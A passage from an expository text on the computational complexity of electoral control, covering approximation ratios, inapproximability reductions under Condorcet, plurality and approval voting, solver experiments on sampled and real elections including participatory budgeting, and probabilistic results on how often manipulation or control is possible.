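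The algorithm must have added the last of these 2M + 1 voters because another rival, y, was still ahead. By the same reasoning, fewer than M of the 2M voters before that one can disapprove y, so at least M + 1 approve both z and y. Each ballot has only three approvals, so these M + 1 voters approve only p, z and y. The algorithm must have added the last of them because of another rival, w. But the M voters before that one all disapprove w, so p would already have caught w, which is a contradiction. The algorithm therefore never needs more than 3M voters. For larger t, the same argument continues until the ballots have no room for another rival.

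The ratio cannot be lower than t for this algorithm. In an example for 3-approval, p has rivals a, b, c, d and e, and one registered voter of weight 6 approves a, b and c. The pool has a voter of weight 6 who approves p, d and e, and three voters of weight 9 who each approve p and two of a, b and c. Heaviest-first adds all three of the heavier voters:

| Added voters | p | a | b | c | d and e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
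| None | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 each |
| Weight 9, approves p, b, c | 9 | 6 | 15 | 15 | 0 each |
| Weight 9, approves p, a, c | 18 | 15 | 15 | 24 | 0 each |
| Weight 9, approves p, a, b | 27 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 0 each |

Adding just the voter of weight 6 would have been enough, since all six candidates would then tie on 6 points. Heaviest-first never reaches this voter because it stops once p catches up.

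### What a ratio tells an auditor

Approximation algorithms can also help people who want to protect an election. *Weighted Electoral Control* responds to a referee who asked whether it was wise to develop them if the users might not be "the good guys". It argues that wrongdoers may build such algorithms anyway, and that people choosing a voting rule need to know its weaknesses. It adds that trying to help a candidate win can be a legitimate part of politics.

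Suppose an auditor wants to know how many additional voters it would take to make p win a 3-approval election. If heaviest-first returns a plan that adds 12 voters, its approximation ratio of 3 means that every successful plan adds at least 12/3 = 4 voters. A chair who can add only three voters therefore cannot make p win, even with unlimited computing power, a guarantee that NP-hardness does not provide for a particular election.

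The auditor can often get a tighter bound on the smallest plan by calculating M directly. The proof shows that the algorithm's plan has at most 3M voters, so if that plan has 12 voters, M is at least 4 and may be higher. If catching the most difficult rival alone takes nine voters, for example, every successful plan has at least nine, and the smallest has between nine and 12.

The covering program gives another lower bound. If its variables may take any value between 0 and 1, instead of only 0 or 1, a computer can find the minimum in polynomial time. Allowing fractions cannot raise the minimum, so the result is never higher than the number of voters the chair must add. In the election with rivals l and r, the minimum is 3 even with fractions, so the three-voter plan is the smallest. In other elections, the minimum with fractions may be well below the true one.

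An O(log m) ratio is less useful for an audit, because nobody can calculate a lower bound for a particular election without knowing the constant. All these bounds also assume the auditor has the right ballots, including those of people who have not yet voted.

An approximation algorithm may not determine whether a fixed budget is enough for the chair to succeed. If an algorithm with ratio 3 returns a plan that uses 12 voters, a budget of 12 or more is enough and a budget of three or less is not. Budgets from four to 11 remain undecided. Better lower bounds and smaller plans can narrow this range, but no polynomial-time method can eliminate it in every election unless P = NP, since that would solve the original NP-hard problem.

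The election with 14 rivals has the same difficulty on a small scale. The greedy method returns three voters, and at least two are necessary because no single voter disapproves all 14 rivals. These facts do not show whether a budget of two is enough. The chair can find out here by testing all ten pairs of voters, but with a larger pool and budget there would soon be too many sets to test.

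## Control problems that cannot be approximated

Under approval voting, a chair who can add or delete voters can quickly find out whether any plan would make p win. For most of the other NP-hard problems in the table of classic results, that question is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any approximation ratio unless P = NP. Bui and colleagues finished classifying every NP-hard entry in that table, with and without weights. Only three of the problems can be approximated: making p win by adding voters under approval voting, by deleting voters under approval voting, or by deleting candidates under plurality.

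### Why no ratio is possible

If it is NP-hard to decide whether a chair can succeed when the plan may involve any number of voters or candidates, then no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest successful plan within any ratio unless P = NP. Even an algorithm whose plans were up to a million times larger than necessary would have to return a working plan whenever one existed. The chair could run it and count the votes under its plan to learn whether success is possible, which would solve the NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

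A control problem that is hard with a limit k may be easy without one. Under approval voting, control by adding at most k voters is NP-hard, but a chair with no limit can add all of p's supporters. To prove an unlimited version hard, one has to design the votes so that adding or deleting too much makes the chair fail.

Partition problems have no numerical limit to approximate. The chair splits the voters or candidates into two groups, and either p wins or p does not. An approximation algorithm must first find a successful partition, which already answers the yes-or-no question. This is true whatever measure is used to rank successful partitions, including Brelsford's proposal to prefer groups of nearly equal size. Every NP-hard partition problem is therefore inapproximable. This covers partition of candidates under plurality, partition of voters under plurality when ties promote, and constructive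 partition of voters under Condorcet and approval voting.

Even when a chair can quickly find a successful partition, finding the most even one may be hard. Bui and colleagues leave those problems open.

### Deleting voters under Condorcet voting

Under plurality, a chair who can delete any number of voters can make p win by keeping only those who rank p first. This also works under Condorcet voting if at least one voter ranks p first. If nobody does, p can win only as a compromise, and the chair must keep a mix of voters under which p beats every rival head-to-head. Deleting everyone does not help, because p cannot beat any rival without voters.

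Bui and colleagues proved that finding such a mix is NP-hard, a result they call surprising. They reduce from Hitting Set, in which we must choose at most k elements so that every subset in a given family contains at least one of them. For example, with the subsets {1,2} and {2,3} and k = 1, the only solution is to choose element 2.

In the corresponding election, p's rivals are u for {1,2}, v for {2,3}, and three others, d₁, d₂ and e. Voters y₁, y₂ and y₃ represent the elements.

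| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| x₁ | u > v > d₂ > p > d₁ > e |
| x₂ | d₁ > p > d₂ > e > u > v |
| y₁ | v > e > p > d₁ > d₂ > u |
| y₂ | e > p > d₁ > d₂ > u > v |
| y₃ | u > e > p > d₁ > d₂ > v |

Each element's voter ranks p above the subsets that contain the element and below those that do not. If the chair keeps x₁, x₂ and y₂, p beats every rival by two votes to one. This is the only one of the 32 groups of voters the chair could keep that makes p win. If the chair keeps y₁ instead of y₂, for example, p loses to v.

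In general, the election has k + 1 voters of the x type and as many rivals of the d type, and the proof has four steps:

- The chair must keep every x voter. Without x₁, each remaining voter ranks exactly one of d₁ and e above p, so p cannot beat both. The same holds for the other x voters.
- The x voters give p a lead of k + 1 over e. Every y voter prefers e to p, so the chair can keep at most k of them.
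- Among the x voters, each d rival is k − 1 votes ahead of p. Every y voter prefers p to these rivals, so the chair must keep at least k.
- With exactly k of the y voters, p beats a subset's candidate only if at least one of them prefers p to it. The elements they represent must therefore hit every subset.

The votes now encode the limit k from Hitting Set. The chair's preferred candidate loses to e if the chair keeps too many y voters, and fails to beat the d rivals if the chair keeps too few.

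### Adding voters under Condorcet voting

For adding voters, Bui and colleagues adapt the 1992 proof by Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, which reduces from Exact Cover by Three-Sets. The rivals of p are the 3k elements and one more candidate, c. Of the registered voters, k − 1 rank all the elements first, then p, then c, and two rank p first, then c, then the elements. Each subset has an unregistered voter who ranks its three elements first, then c, then p, then the other elements.

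All k + 1 registered voters prefer p to c, and every unregistered voter prefers c to p, so p beats c only if the chair adds at most k voters. Before any additions, p is k − 3 votes behind each element (we can assume that k is at least 3). After k additions, p beats an element only if at most one added voter ranks it above p. With fewer additions, p loses to or ties with any element that an added voter ranks above p, and each added voter ranks three elements above p. So p can win only if the chair adds k voters whose subsets do not overlap, and those subsets form an exact cover.

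Such a proof cannot work under approval voting, because adding more of p's supporters never hurts p.

### Adding candidates, or deleting them to stop a winner

The 1992 problem of adding candidates set no limit on the number added, so its NP-hardness under plurality rules out any approximation ratio for making the preferred candidate p win. Bui and colleagues credit Brelsford with showing in 2007 that adding candidates is inapproximable for both constructive and destructive control.

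Deleting candidates to stop a target t needed a new argument. The chair cannot delete t, and deleting everyone else makes t win. Bui and colleagues reuse an election by Hemaspaandra and colleagues that also starts from Hitting Set, and show that it remains hard without a limit. For the subsets above, the candidates are t, a rival w and the elements 1, 2 and 3, and there are 43 voters:

| Voters | Ranking begins |
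|---|---|
| 16 | t > w |
| 13 | w > t |
| 4 | 1 > 2 > t |
| 4 | 2 > 3 > t |
| 2 for each element | that element > w |

Only candidate w can catch up with t in votes. Each element the chair deletes gives w two more votes, but if the chair deletes every element of a subset, that subset's four voters switch to t.

| Elements still running | t | w |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 16 | 13 |
| 2 and 3 | 16 | 15 |
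| only 2 | 16 | 17 |
| only 3 | 20 | 17 |
| none | 24 | 19 |

Candidate w can overtake t only if at most k elements remain as candidates and these elements hit every subset. A chair who deletes too many candidates can therefore make the plan fail.

### Deleting candidates to make p win

A chair who wants p to win can delete every other candidate. If p is not already the sole winner, at least one deletion is necessary, so with m candidates this plan is at most m − 1 times as large as the smallest one. The problem therefore has an approximation algorithm with a ratio of m. This result is not specific to plurality, because the same plan works under any rule that elects a candidate who runs alone. In a race with 41 candidates, the plan deletes 40 even if one deletion would be enough.

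Bui and colleagues use Minimum k-Union to see whether a much better ratio is possible. In this problem, the task is to choose k subsets from a given family so that their union is as small as possible. For example, if the subsets are {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} and {4,5} and k = 3, the best choice is the first three, whose union has three elements.

Their reduction turns the five elements into candidates and adds p and six buffer candidates. It produces the following voters:

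| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 for each subset | the subset's elements, then p, then everyone else |
| 2 | p first |
| 4 | the six buffers in a fixed order, then the elements, then p |

At the start, p has 2 votes and the first buffer has 4, so p needs at least three more. A subset's voter switches to p only after the chair has deleted all the subset's elements. Deleting 1, 2 and 3 gives p three more votes, and p wins by 5 votes to 4. Deleting a buffer only passes its votes to the next one, and deleting all six buffers takes more deletions than removing all five elements. The minimum number of deletions p needs to win therefore equals the number of elements in the smallest union, so an approximation algorithm for the chair's problem would give the same ratio for Minimum k-Union.

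In *Minimizing the Union*, Chlamtáč, Dinitz and Makarychev (2016) give an algorithm for Minimum k-Union whose ratio is close to m^(1/4), where m is the number of subsets, and show that a substantially better ratio is impossible if the Hypergraph Dense versus Random conjecture is true. The algorithm does not help the chair, because the reduction turns union problems into elections, not elections into union problems.

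### The conjecture behind the bound

A hypergraph is a network whose links may join more than two points. In Minimum k-Union, the points are elements and the links are subsets. The conjecture states that polynomial-time algorithms cannot reliably distinguish a hypergraph whose links are completely random from one that contains a hidden group of points with many links among themselves, if the group is small enough and not too dense.

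Suppose the average point in a random hypergraph with n points belongs to about n^α links, and the average point in a hidden group of h points belongs to h^β links within the group. A group meets the conjecture's density condition if β is even slightly smaller than α.

The links in a hidden group have a small union, while any group of the same size in a random hypergraph has a much larger one. An algorithm for Minimum k-Union with a ratio smaller than this gap could therefore tell whether a hypergraph contains a hidden group. The gap approaches m^(1/4) as each link joins more points.

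Bui and colleagues state the resulting bound for elections as m^(1/4), where m is now the number of candidates. The two papers together imply a much stronger bound. Chlamtáč and colleagues show that, if the conjecture is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of n^(1−ε) for any fixed ε above zero, where n is the number of elements. The reduction turns subsets into voters and elements into candidates, with n elements producing 2n + 2 candidates. Under the conjecture, then, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee the chair a ratio of even m^0.99, and deleting every candidate but p gives close to the best possible guarantee.

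The conjecture is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Bui and colleagues also give a logarithmic lower bound that assumes only P ≠ NP, but their support for it is doubtful. They cite a logarithmic limit on approximating Maximum Coverage, the problem of choosing k subsets with the largest union. According to Chlamtáč and colleagues, however, a known algorithm for that problem always covers at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the maximum.

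The conjecture still appeared to be open in late 2026, although the evidence mostly concerns graphs, in which every link joins two points. That October, *An n^(0.3+ε)-Approximation for Steiner k-Forest* (Chlamtáč, 2026) relied on the graph version as an unrefuted conjecture and cited supporting results on Sum-of-Squares, a powerful general method for optimisation problems. This evidence supports the bounds for elections only indirectly, because they need links that join many points.

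Long-standing questions about approximation can now be settled quickly. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of 372 mathematical results on 6 October, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. That proof shows that approximating certain problems is NP-hard in the worst case, so it does not by itself settle the Dense versus Random conjecture, which is about random hypergraphs. Refuting that conjecture would remove the support for the bound on deleting candidates, but the other inapproximability results here would stand because they assume only P ≠ NP.

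### Adding voters in bundles

Adding voters one at a time is trivial under plurality, but adding them in bundles can make the problem inapproximable. Kellerhals, Korenwein and colleagues (2017) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Variants of Combinatorial Voter Control in Elections* that the bundled version is NP-hard even if the chair may add any number of bundles. In their model, the chair's preferred candidate p only needs to tie for first place.

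A reduction from Set Cover shows where the difficulty comes from. There are two candidates, p and g. Each element is an unregistered voter who supports p, and each subset is a speaker who supports g but brings along the voters for that subset's elements. If the chair approaches one of p's supporters directly, more supporters of g than there are elements come too. Among registered voters, g leads p by the number of elements minus k.

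p loses one vote for every speaker and gains one for every element brought, however many speakers bring it. If k speakers bring all the elements, p ties for first. A plan with fewer speakers can miss some elements and still let p tie, but adding one speaker for each missing element would then complete a cover with at most k subsets. So p can tie for first exactly when such a cover exists.

With unlimited deletions the problem is trivial in this model, because deleting every voter leaves all the candidates tied at zero. Kellerhals and colleagues report that the chair can find the smallest set of additions in linear time if the bundles are couples who always vote or stay home together. If the bundles are larger but do not overlap, making p win is NP-hard, while preventing p from winning takes polynomial time.

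### The same problems on an axis

The next table compares these results with those for single-peaked votes. "Exact" means that a polynomial-time algorithm finds the smallest successful plan or, for partition, a successful partition.

| Control problem | Unrestricted votes | Single-peaked votes |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet: adding, deleting or partitioning voters to make p win | no guaranteed ratio | exact |
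| Plurality: adding candidates, for either goal | no guaranteed ratio | exact |
| Plurality: deleting candidates to stop t | no guaranteed ratio | exact |
| Plurality: deleting candidates to make p win | m, and hardly better if the conjecture is true | exact |
| Approval: adding or deleting voters to make p win | logarithmic | exact |
| Plurality: adding voters in arbitrary bundles | no guaranteed ratio | no guaranteed ratio |

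Under Condorcet voting, the hard elections for deleting voters are those in which nobody ranks p first. If the voters' preferences are single-peaked, the chair can give up on these elections at once, because we saw that no deletions can make p win. The example with x and y voters is not single-peaked, since e, u and v each come last on some ballot and only the two candidates at the ends of an axis can come last.

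An axis removes the difficulty of Minimum k-Union in a similar way. In the reduction, a voter may rank any set of candidates above p, but on an axis, a voter whose favourite is to the left of p ranks only an unbroken run of candidates immediately to the left of p above it. Of any two such runs on the same side, one contains the other, so their union is the longer run. To move k voters to p, the chair only has to choose how far to delete on each side, which is why the exact algorithm tries every pair of distances.

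These problems are hard because arbitrary rankings can be combined freely, not because of the voting rule or the type of control alone. How well a problem can be approximated on unrestricted votes is therefore a poor guide to whether restricting votes to an axis makes it easy. Approval and Condorcet voting differ sharply on unrestricted votes, yet control by adding or deleting voters can be solved exactly for both on an axis.

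With arbitrary bundles, the difficulty comes from which voters bring which others. The construction above has only two candidates, so its votes are both single-peaked and single-crossing. The polynomial-time algorithm for bundles with single-crossing votes therefore also needs restrictions on the bundles, such as requiring the voters in each bundle to have similar rankings.

### What remains possible for a chair

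An inapproximable problem can have many easy instances. In a Condorcet election, a chair who may delete voters can make p win if at least one voter ranks p first, by deleting all the others, although this may delete far more voters than necessary. Bui and colleagues also note that some NP-hard control problems become tractable with few voters or few candidates.

These theorems also apply only to plans that make p win. A chair could instead improve p's position as much as possible within a fixed budget, which under Condorcet voting could mean having p beat as many rivals as possible. In the example for deleting voters, keeping x₁, x₂ and y₁ lets p beat four of the five rivals. This does not make p the Condorcet winner, but it could be useful to a chair who is unsure of some votes and hopes that p will also win the last contest.

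For the problems with no guaranteed approximation ratio, auditors also have no polynomial-time method that correctly determines in every election whether a chair with unlimited resources could succeed, unless P = NP. Like NP-hardness, this is a worst-case limit, so a program could still give the right answer in most real elections.

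## Measuring solving time on sampled and real elections

Researchers time solvers on many elections because a proof that a control problem is NP-hard or inapproximable does not show how long a computer would take on the elections a chair is likely to face. The experiments so far suggest that when control is possible, a simple program often finds a plan quickly. However, most of these experiments use small or artificial elections.

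### Setting up a test

The votes can come from a random model or from real ballots. The simplest model, impartial culture, gives every voter a ranking chosen independently and uniformly at random. Real ballots are available from PrefLib, which mostly holds rankings, and from Pabulib, a library of votes on city budgets. In *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice*, Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues recommend using several sources. They suggest that political elections typically have at most 20 candidates and at least 2,000 voters, while votes within institutions typically have up to 30 candidates and 30 to 2,000 voters.

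An exact solver either finds a plan or proves that none exists, unless it runs out of time first. A heuristic only searches for plans, so control may still be possible when it finds none.

A study should count these outcomes separately, because NP-hardness protects an election only when a plan exists and the chair cannot find it. If no plan exists, the chair would fail with those votes even if P = NP.

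### Bucklin, fallback and plurality voting

*Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting* (Rothe and Schend, 2012) reports the first large experiment on control. Under Bucklin voting, officials count first places, then first and second places together, and so on until more than half the voters support some candidate. If several candidates pass this mark in the same round, the one with the most support wins. Fallback voting works the same way, but voters rank only the candidates they approve, and if nobody reaches a majority, the candidate with the most approvals wins. Rothe and Schend chose fallback voting because it is resistant to 20 of the 22 standard types of control they list, the most known for any natural rule whose winner can be found efficiently.

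They used elections with 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 candidates and the same options for the number of voters, giving 36 sizes. They generated 500 elections for each combination of size, rule, type of control and vote model, about 1.8 million in total. Half came from impartial culture and half from a "two mainstreams" model, which draws two rankings at random. Each voter then casts each of these with probability 1/3 and a different ranking otherwise. In voter control, the chair could add or delete up to a third as many voters as were registered.

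Their program first checked for simple signs that control was impossible, such as every voter ranking p last. It then sorted the voters or candidates by how much changing them should help and tried sets of them in that order. It stopped after ten minutes on an ordinary desktop computer.

The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the 36 sizes, followed by the overall share of timeouts. Timeouts count as failures in the success rates.

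| Control | Success, impartial culture | Success, two mainstreams | Timeouts, impartial culture | Timeouts, two mainstreams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, adding candidates, constructive | 0–20% | 0–3% | 50% | 34% |
| Plurality, adding candidates, destructive | 70–99% | 47–60% | 7% | 25% |
| Plurality, deleting candidates, constructive | 5–66% | 22–40% | 37% | 35% |
| Plurality, partition of voters with ties promoted, constructive | 0–54% | 0–13% | 24% | 23% |
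| Plurality, partition of voters with ties promoted, destructive | 55–100% | 15–59% | 4% | 35% |
| Bucklin, adding voters, constructive | 2–99% | 1–41% | 11% | 6% |
| Bucklin, deleting voters, constructive | 2–100% | 1–42% | 11% | 7% |

All seven problems are NP-hard, but the results differed widely. Destructive control succeeded much more often than constructive control. In voter control, success became more common with more voters and less common with more candidates.

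Rothe and Schend conclude that a chair can often control elections in practice despite NP-hardness. They suggest that the intricate elections in hardness proofs are unlikely to arise at random. In their later survey, *Challenges to complexity shields that are supposed to protect elections against manipulation* (2013), they add that the really hard instances might never occur in practice.

### What the timeouts contain

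The detailed counts show why timeouts need their own column. These are for constructive control by adding candidates under fallback voting with impartial culture:

| Candidates | Voters | Plan found | Proved impossible | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | 34 | 466 | 0 |
| 16 | 64 | 40 | 460 | 0 |
| 16 | 128 | 40 | 0 | 460 |
| 32 | 128 | 17 | 0 | 483 |
| 128 | 128 | 1 | 0 | 499 |

With 16 candidates, the program found 40 plans whether there were 64 or 128 voters. The other 460 runs all ended in proofs of impossibility with 64 voters, but all timed out with 128. The program probably still found nearly every plan that existed but no longer had time to rule out the remaining sets, which would have been of little use to a chair anyway. Rothe and Schend likewise conjecture that control is impossible in most of the larger elections that time out.

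The counts are much harder to interpret with 128 candidates. The program found only one plan, either because plans were rare or because it could try only a tiny fraction of the sets. If the chair may add up to a third of 16 candidates, there are 6,884 sets to try. With 32 candidates there are about 108 million, and the program would have to test about 180,000 a second to finish in ten minutes.

Timeouts also depend on the solver. This one was written in Octave, a numerical language that is slow at this kind of search, and it tried sets one by one with few ways to rule out many at once. A better program might solve many of the elections that timed out.

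### Replacing candidates in small elections

*Controlling Elections by Replacing Candidates or Votes* (Loreggia, Narodytska and colleagues, 2015) studies a chair who must add as many candidates as they delete, for example to keep a shortlist at a fixed length. Destructive control of this kind is NP-hard under plurality, veto and t-approval, but takes polynomial time under Borda. The paper's experiments on real data suggest that t-approval can still be easy to control in practice.

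The experiments described in Andrea Loreggia's thesis, *Iterative Voting, Control and Sentiment Analysis*, used preferences over types of sushi, T-shirt designs and university courses. For the sushi data, each of 1,000 sampled elections had ten voters, five candidates and between two and five spare candidates. The T-shirt elections had 25 voters. In both data sets, the chair could prevent the current winner from winning in most elections under veto, but in fewer under plurality. The chair also succeeded more often when there were more spare candidates.

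These experiments measure how often control is possible, but they barely test whether it is difficult to compute. With five candidates, one of them a target whom the chair may not delete, and five spares, there are only 125 possible replacements. A computer can try them all almost instantly under any of these rules, so NP-hardness offers no protection against control at this size.

### Few voters

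Some elections have many candidates but few voters. *Elections with Few Voters* (Chen, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2014) gives the examples of a hiring committee with hundreds of applications and a group of friends choosing a holiday. Such groups usually shorten the list before voting, which gives someone a chance to remove a rival.

Under plurality, a chair who can delete candidates can use the guessing method applied earlier to elections with a few mavericks, but must guess which candidate every voter will end up choosing.

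With 100 applicants and five committee members, there are 100^5, or ten billion, guesses. A computer that checks a million guesses a second would finish in less than three hours, whereas trying every subset of the other 99 applicants would take far too long. With eight members, the same method takes about 300 years, and with 20 members there are more guesses than subsets, so the method no longer helps.

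The running time is a problem because it raises the number of candidates to a power that depends on the number of voters. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the exponential part of the running time depends only on the parameter, here the number of voters. For example, a bound of 2^n × m² steps for n voters and m candidates would be only 2.56 million steps for eight voters and 100 candidates.

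Chen and colleagues found that destructive control by adding or deleting candidates is fixed-parameter tractable or better for every rule they studied, including plurality, veto, Borda and Copeland. Some constructive control problems are also fixed-parameter tractable, but others probably have only algorithms like the guessing method, and some remain NP-hard even with a constant number of voters. They prove hardness in part by encoding a covering problem in elections with eight voters.

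### Few candidates and integer programming

Having few candidates helps more reliably. In candidate control, the chair can try every subset of candidates. In voter control, many voters are interchangeable, so the problem can be written as a small integer program.

Take adding voters under Condorcet voting. The only thing that matters about a voter is which rivals they rank above p. With m candidates there are 2^(m−1) such sets of rivals, so with five candidates there are at most 16 kinds of voter, however large the pool. Let x_S be the number of voters the chair adds who rank exactly the rivals in S above p. For each rival c, the program requires

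(sum of x_S over sets S without c) − (sum of x_S over sets S containing c) ≥ lead(c) + 1,

where lead(c) is the number of registered voters who prefer c to p minus the number who prefer p to c. Each x_S is a whole number no larger than the supply of such voters in the pool, and the program minimises their sum.

A 1983 theorem by Hendrik Lenstra implies that integer programs with a fixed number of variables can be solved in polynomial time. Ten candidates give up to 512 variables and 30 give up to 537 million, though never more than the number of voters in the pool. The theorem doesn't help in practice with programs this large, but a solver may still be fast.

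Modern solvers first allow fractional values, which gives a lower bound on the smallest plan. They then split the problem into cases, for example by requiring x_S to be at most 3 or at least 4, and discard any case whose lower bound is no better than the best plan found so far. A solver that runs out of time can still return its best plan and a lower bound, and researchers could use these to report how much uncertainty a timeout leaves.

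### Deleting projects from real city budgets

The largest recent experiments on real ballots concern participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how a city should spend part of its budget. The most common rule, GreedyAV, considers projects from most to fewest approvals and funds each one that still fits within the budget. Control here means adding or deleting projects to get a particular project funded or to prevent it from being funded.

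*Algorithms for Candidate Control in Greedy Participatory Budgeting Rules* (Schierreich and Sornat, 2026) gives an example with a budget of 63 and six projects that cost, from most to least approved, 50, 20, 10, 5, 3 and 2. GreedyAV funds the projects costing 50, 10 and 3, which leaves nothing for the project costing 2. Deleting the project that costs 3 leaves enough money to fund the one that costs 2.

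Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues (2026) examined 543 real elections, with up to 160 projects and 90,494 voters, in *Participatory Budgeting Project Strength via Candidate Control*. They wanted to show proposers how close their rejected projects came to being funded. They tested GreedyAV and three other rules: GreedyCost, which orders projects by approvals per unit of cost, and Phragmén and Equal Shares, which give voters virtual money to spend on projects they approve.

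| Rule | Rejected projects funded after at most three deletions | Computing time to try all sets of up to three deletions |
|---|---|---|
| GreedyAV | over 47% | 900 hours, together with GreedyCost |
| GreedyCost | 37% | 900 hours, together with GreedyAV |
| Equal Shares | 40% | 5,000 hours |
| Phragmén | 43% | 38,000 hours |

Most of the projects that needed at most three deletions needed only one. These rates are not comparable with those for single-winner elections, because a city funds many projects and deleting an expensive one can free money for several others. The deleted projects may also be unlikely to drop out in reality. Faliszewski and colleagues point out that expensive projects probably have careful proposers who will not miss a deadline.

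Control under GreedyAV is NP-hard even with two voters. The hardness comes from the project costs. In the proof, each project represents a subset in Exact Cover by Three-Sets, and its cost is a base-4 number with a 1 in the position of each of the subset's three elements. With 30 elements, these costs can be around 10^18.

Real projects have much smaller costs, so dynamic programming works. It goes through the projects in order of approvals and stores, for each amount of money that could be left, the fewest deletions that leave exactly that amount. At each step, it compares deleting the project with letting the rule fund or skip it. The number of stored values is at most the number of projects times the budget. This method found the smallest sets of deletions for GreedyAV and GreedyCost across the whole collection in under 51 minutes.

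Such a shortcut is unlikely for Phragmén or Equal Shares, because control under these rules is NP-hard even if every project costs the same. The 38,000 hours for Phragmén amount to more than four years on a single processor core, or about 12 days on one of the 128-core machines Faliszewski and colleagues used. That computation covers only plans with up to three deletions.

The number of deletions can also be too large for exhaustive search. Schierreich and Sornat report that it rarely exceeds ten for most real projects, which they see as a reason to use exact algorithms based on small parameters. But an election with 160 projects has about 2 × 10^15 ways to delete ten others, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take nearly 70 years. Schierreich and Sornat also prove that under GreedyCost and GreedyAV, destructive control by deleting projects is unlikely to be fixed-parameter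 tractable in the number of deletions, even with two voters.

Approximation is no better. With m projects, the chair can guarantee a ratio of m/c for any fixed number c by trying every set of fewer than c deletions and, if none works, deleting all the other projects. Schierreich and Sornat prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a ratio of m^(1−ε) for any fixed ε above zero. For GreedyAV, the exact dynamic program is therefore faster than enumeration and far more informative than any approximation with a guaranteed ratio.

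### How these studies can mislead

Random votes can make control look too easy. Under impartial culture with 128 voters and four candidates, each candidate gets 32 first places on average, typically give or take about five. A chair who can delete 42 voters can easily overturn such small differences. In the two-mainstreams model, two candidates usually start with about a third of the first places each, and success rates are mostly lower. Boehmer and colleagues call impartial culture "highly unrealistic", but 16.2% of the 130 papers in their survey with experiments on rankings used no other source of votes. Real data can also be a poor match, since we can learn little from preferences over sushi about how people vote on colleagues or parties.

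Counting timeouts as protection makes control look harder than it is. In the experiment with 128 voters and 16 candidates, it would suggest that computational difficulty protected 92% of the elections, although the results for 64 voters suggest that control was impossible in most of them. Assuming that control was impossible in every election that timed out would also be wrong, because it would hide any elections that computational difficulty does protect.

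Success rates are also misleading if they include elections that p already wins. With four candidates and random votes, a chair who does nothing would appear to succeed about 25% of the time, because a randomly chosen p wins that often. Rothe and Schend must have avoided this, since their chair succeeded by adding candidates in at most 5.4% of four-candidate fallback elections under impartial culture. Faliszewski and colleagues separately count projects that need no deletions.

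Finally, all these experiments give the chair every ballot. The studies of real ballots use votes already cast, which suits an organiser explaining a result but not a chair who must act before the vote. A more realistic test would give the solver only a sample of the ballots, or last year's ballots, and then check its plan against the actual votes. A plan that wins by a single vote on the sample would often fail, so the success rates above are probably too high for a chair who relies on polls or guesswork.

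## What theorems say about how often control is possible or easy to find

Theorems can cover whole classes of elections, whereas experiments cover only the elections sampled. Some theorems concern how often a successful control action exists, and others concern how often a fast method finds one. If a chair could change the result in 1% of elections, and a fast program finds a way to do so in 99% of those, then computational difficulty prevents control in only one election in 10,000.

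Most of these theorems are about manipulation by voters. Only a few cover control.

### How often a misreport pays

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers every voting rule that can elect at least three different candidates and is not a dictatorship. Under any such rule, there is at least one election in which some voter gains by misreporting their preferences. The theorem does not show how common such elections are.

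Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan gave a first general answer in 2008, and published a fuller version with Keller as *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011). They consider elections with three candidates, draw every ballot uniformly at random, and replace one randomly chosen voter's ballot with another random one. If the voting rule is far from any dictatorship and from any rule that only ever elects two of the candidates, the new ballot produces a winner whom the voter ranked higher on the original ballot with probability at least one over some fixed power of the number of voters.

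Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, extended the result to q ≥ 4 candidates for rules that treat all candidates alike. They proved that some voter can gain in a random election with n voters with probability at least

10⁻⁴ ε² n⁻³ q⁻³⁰,

where ε measures how far the rule is from a dictatorship. Mossel and Rácz then dropped the condition of equal treatment in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011), at the price of a much smaller bound, ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ q¹⁶⁶).

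With 1,000 voters and four candidates, the first bound is below 10⁻³¹ and the second below 10⁻³³⁹, whatever the rule. Mossel and Rácz note that their bounds are not tight, and for familiar rules the true probability is far higher, but the theorems guarantee only these tiny probabilities. Isaksson and colleagues' conclusion that computational hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely" is correct but quite weak.

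Faliszewski and colleagues warn that many people misread the 2008 paper *Elections can be manipulated often*. In their account, it proves that the probability of a successful misreport cannot go to zero very quickly as the electorate grows, but not that the probability stays above zero in the limit. For a single voter, it does go to zero under a very wide class of rules. Xia (2022), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, proved that the probability is at most a constant divided by √n, where n is the number of voters, when the number of candidates is fixed and every ranking has at least some minimum probability.

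Groups of voters do better if they are large enough. Xia and Conitzer showed in 2008 that the threshold is around √n, where n is the number of voters, when voters draw their rankings independently from one distribution that meets certain conditions. As the electorate grows, a coalition of n^0.4 voters almost never succeeds, while a coalition of n^0.6 can almost always elect anyone it likes. In an electorate of a million, those coalitions have about 250 and 4,000 members.

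### How often a chair can change the result through the voters

Xia also covers control by adding or deleting voters, and notes that earlier work had hardly analysed how often it succeeds. The theorem addresses only whether successful control exists, not how easy it is to find. It applies to point-scoring rules such as plurality and Borda, and to single transferable vote, Bucklin, maximin and several others, but not to approval ballots.

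The semi-random model mixes worst-case choices with chance. An imaginary adversary assigns each voter a probability distribution over rankings from an allowed set, so as to make control as likely as possible. The voters then draw their rankings independently. Each allowed distribution must give every ranking at least some minimum probability, and some mixture of the allowed distributions must be uniform. If only the uniform distribution is allowed, the adversary has no choice and the model is impartial culture.

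For a chair who may add or delete up to B voters, the probability of being able to change the result in the desired direction is

Θ(min{B/√n, 1}).

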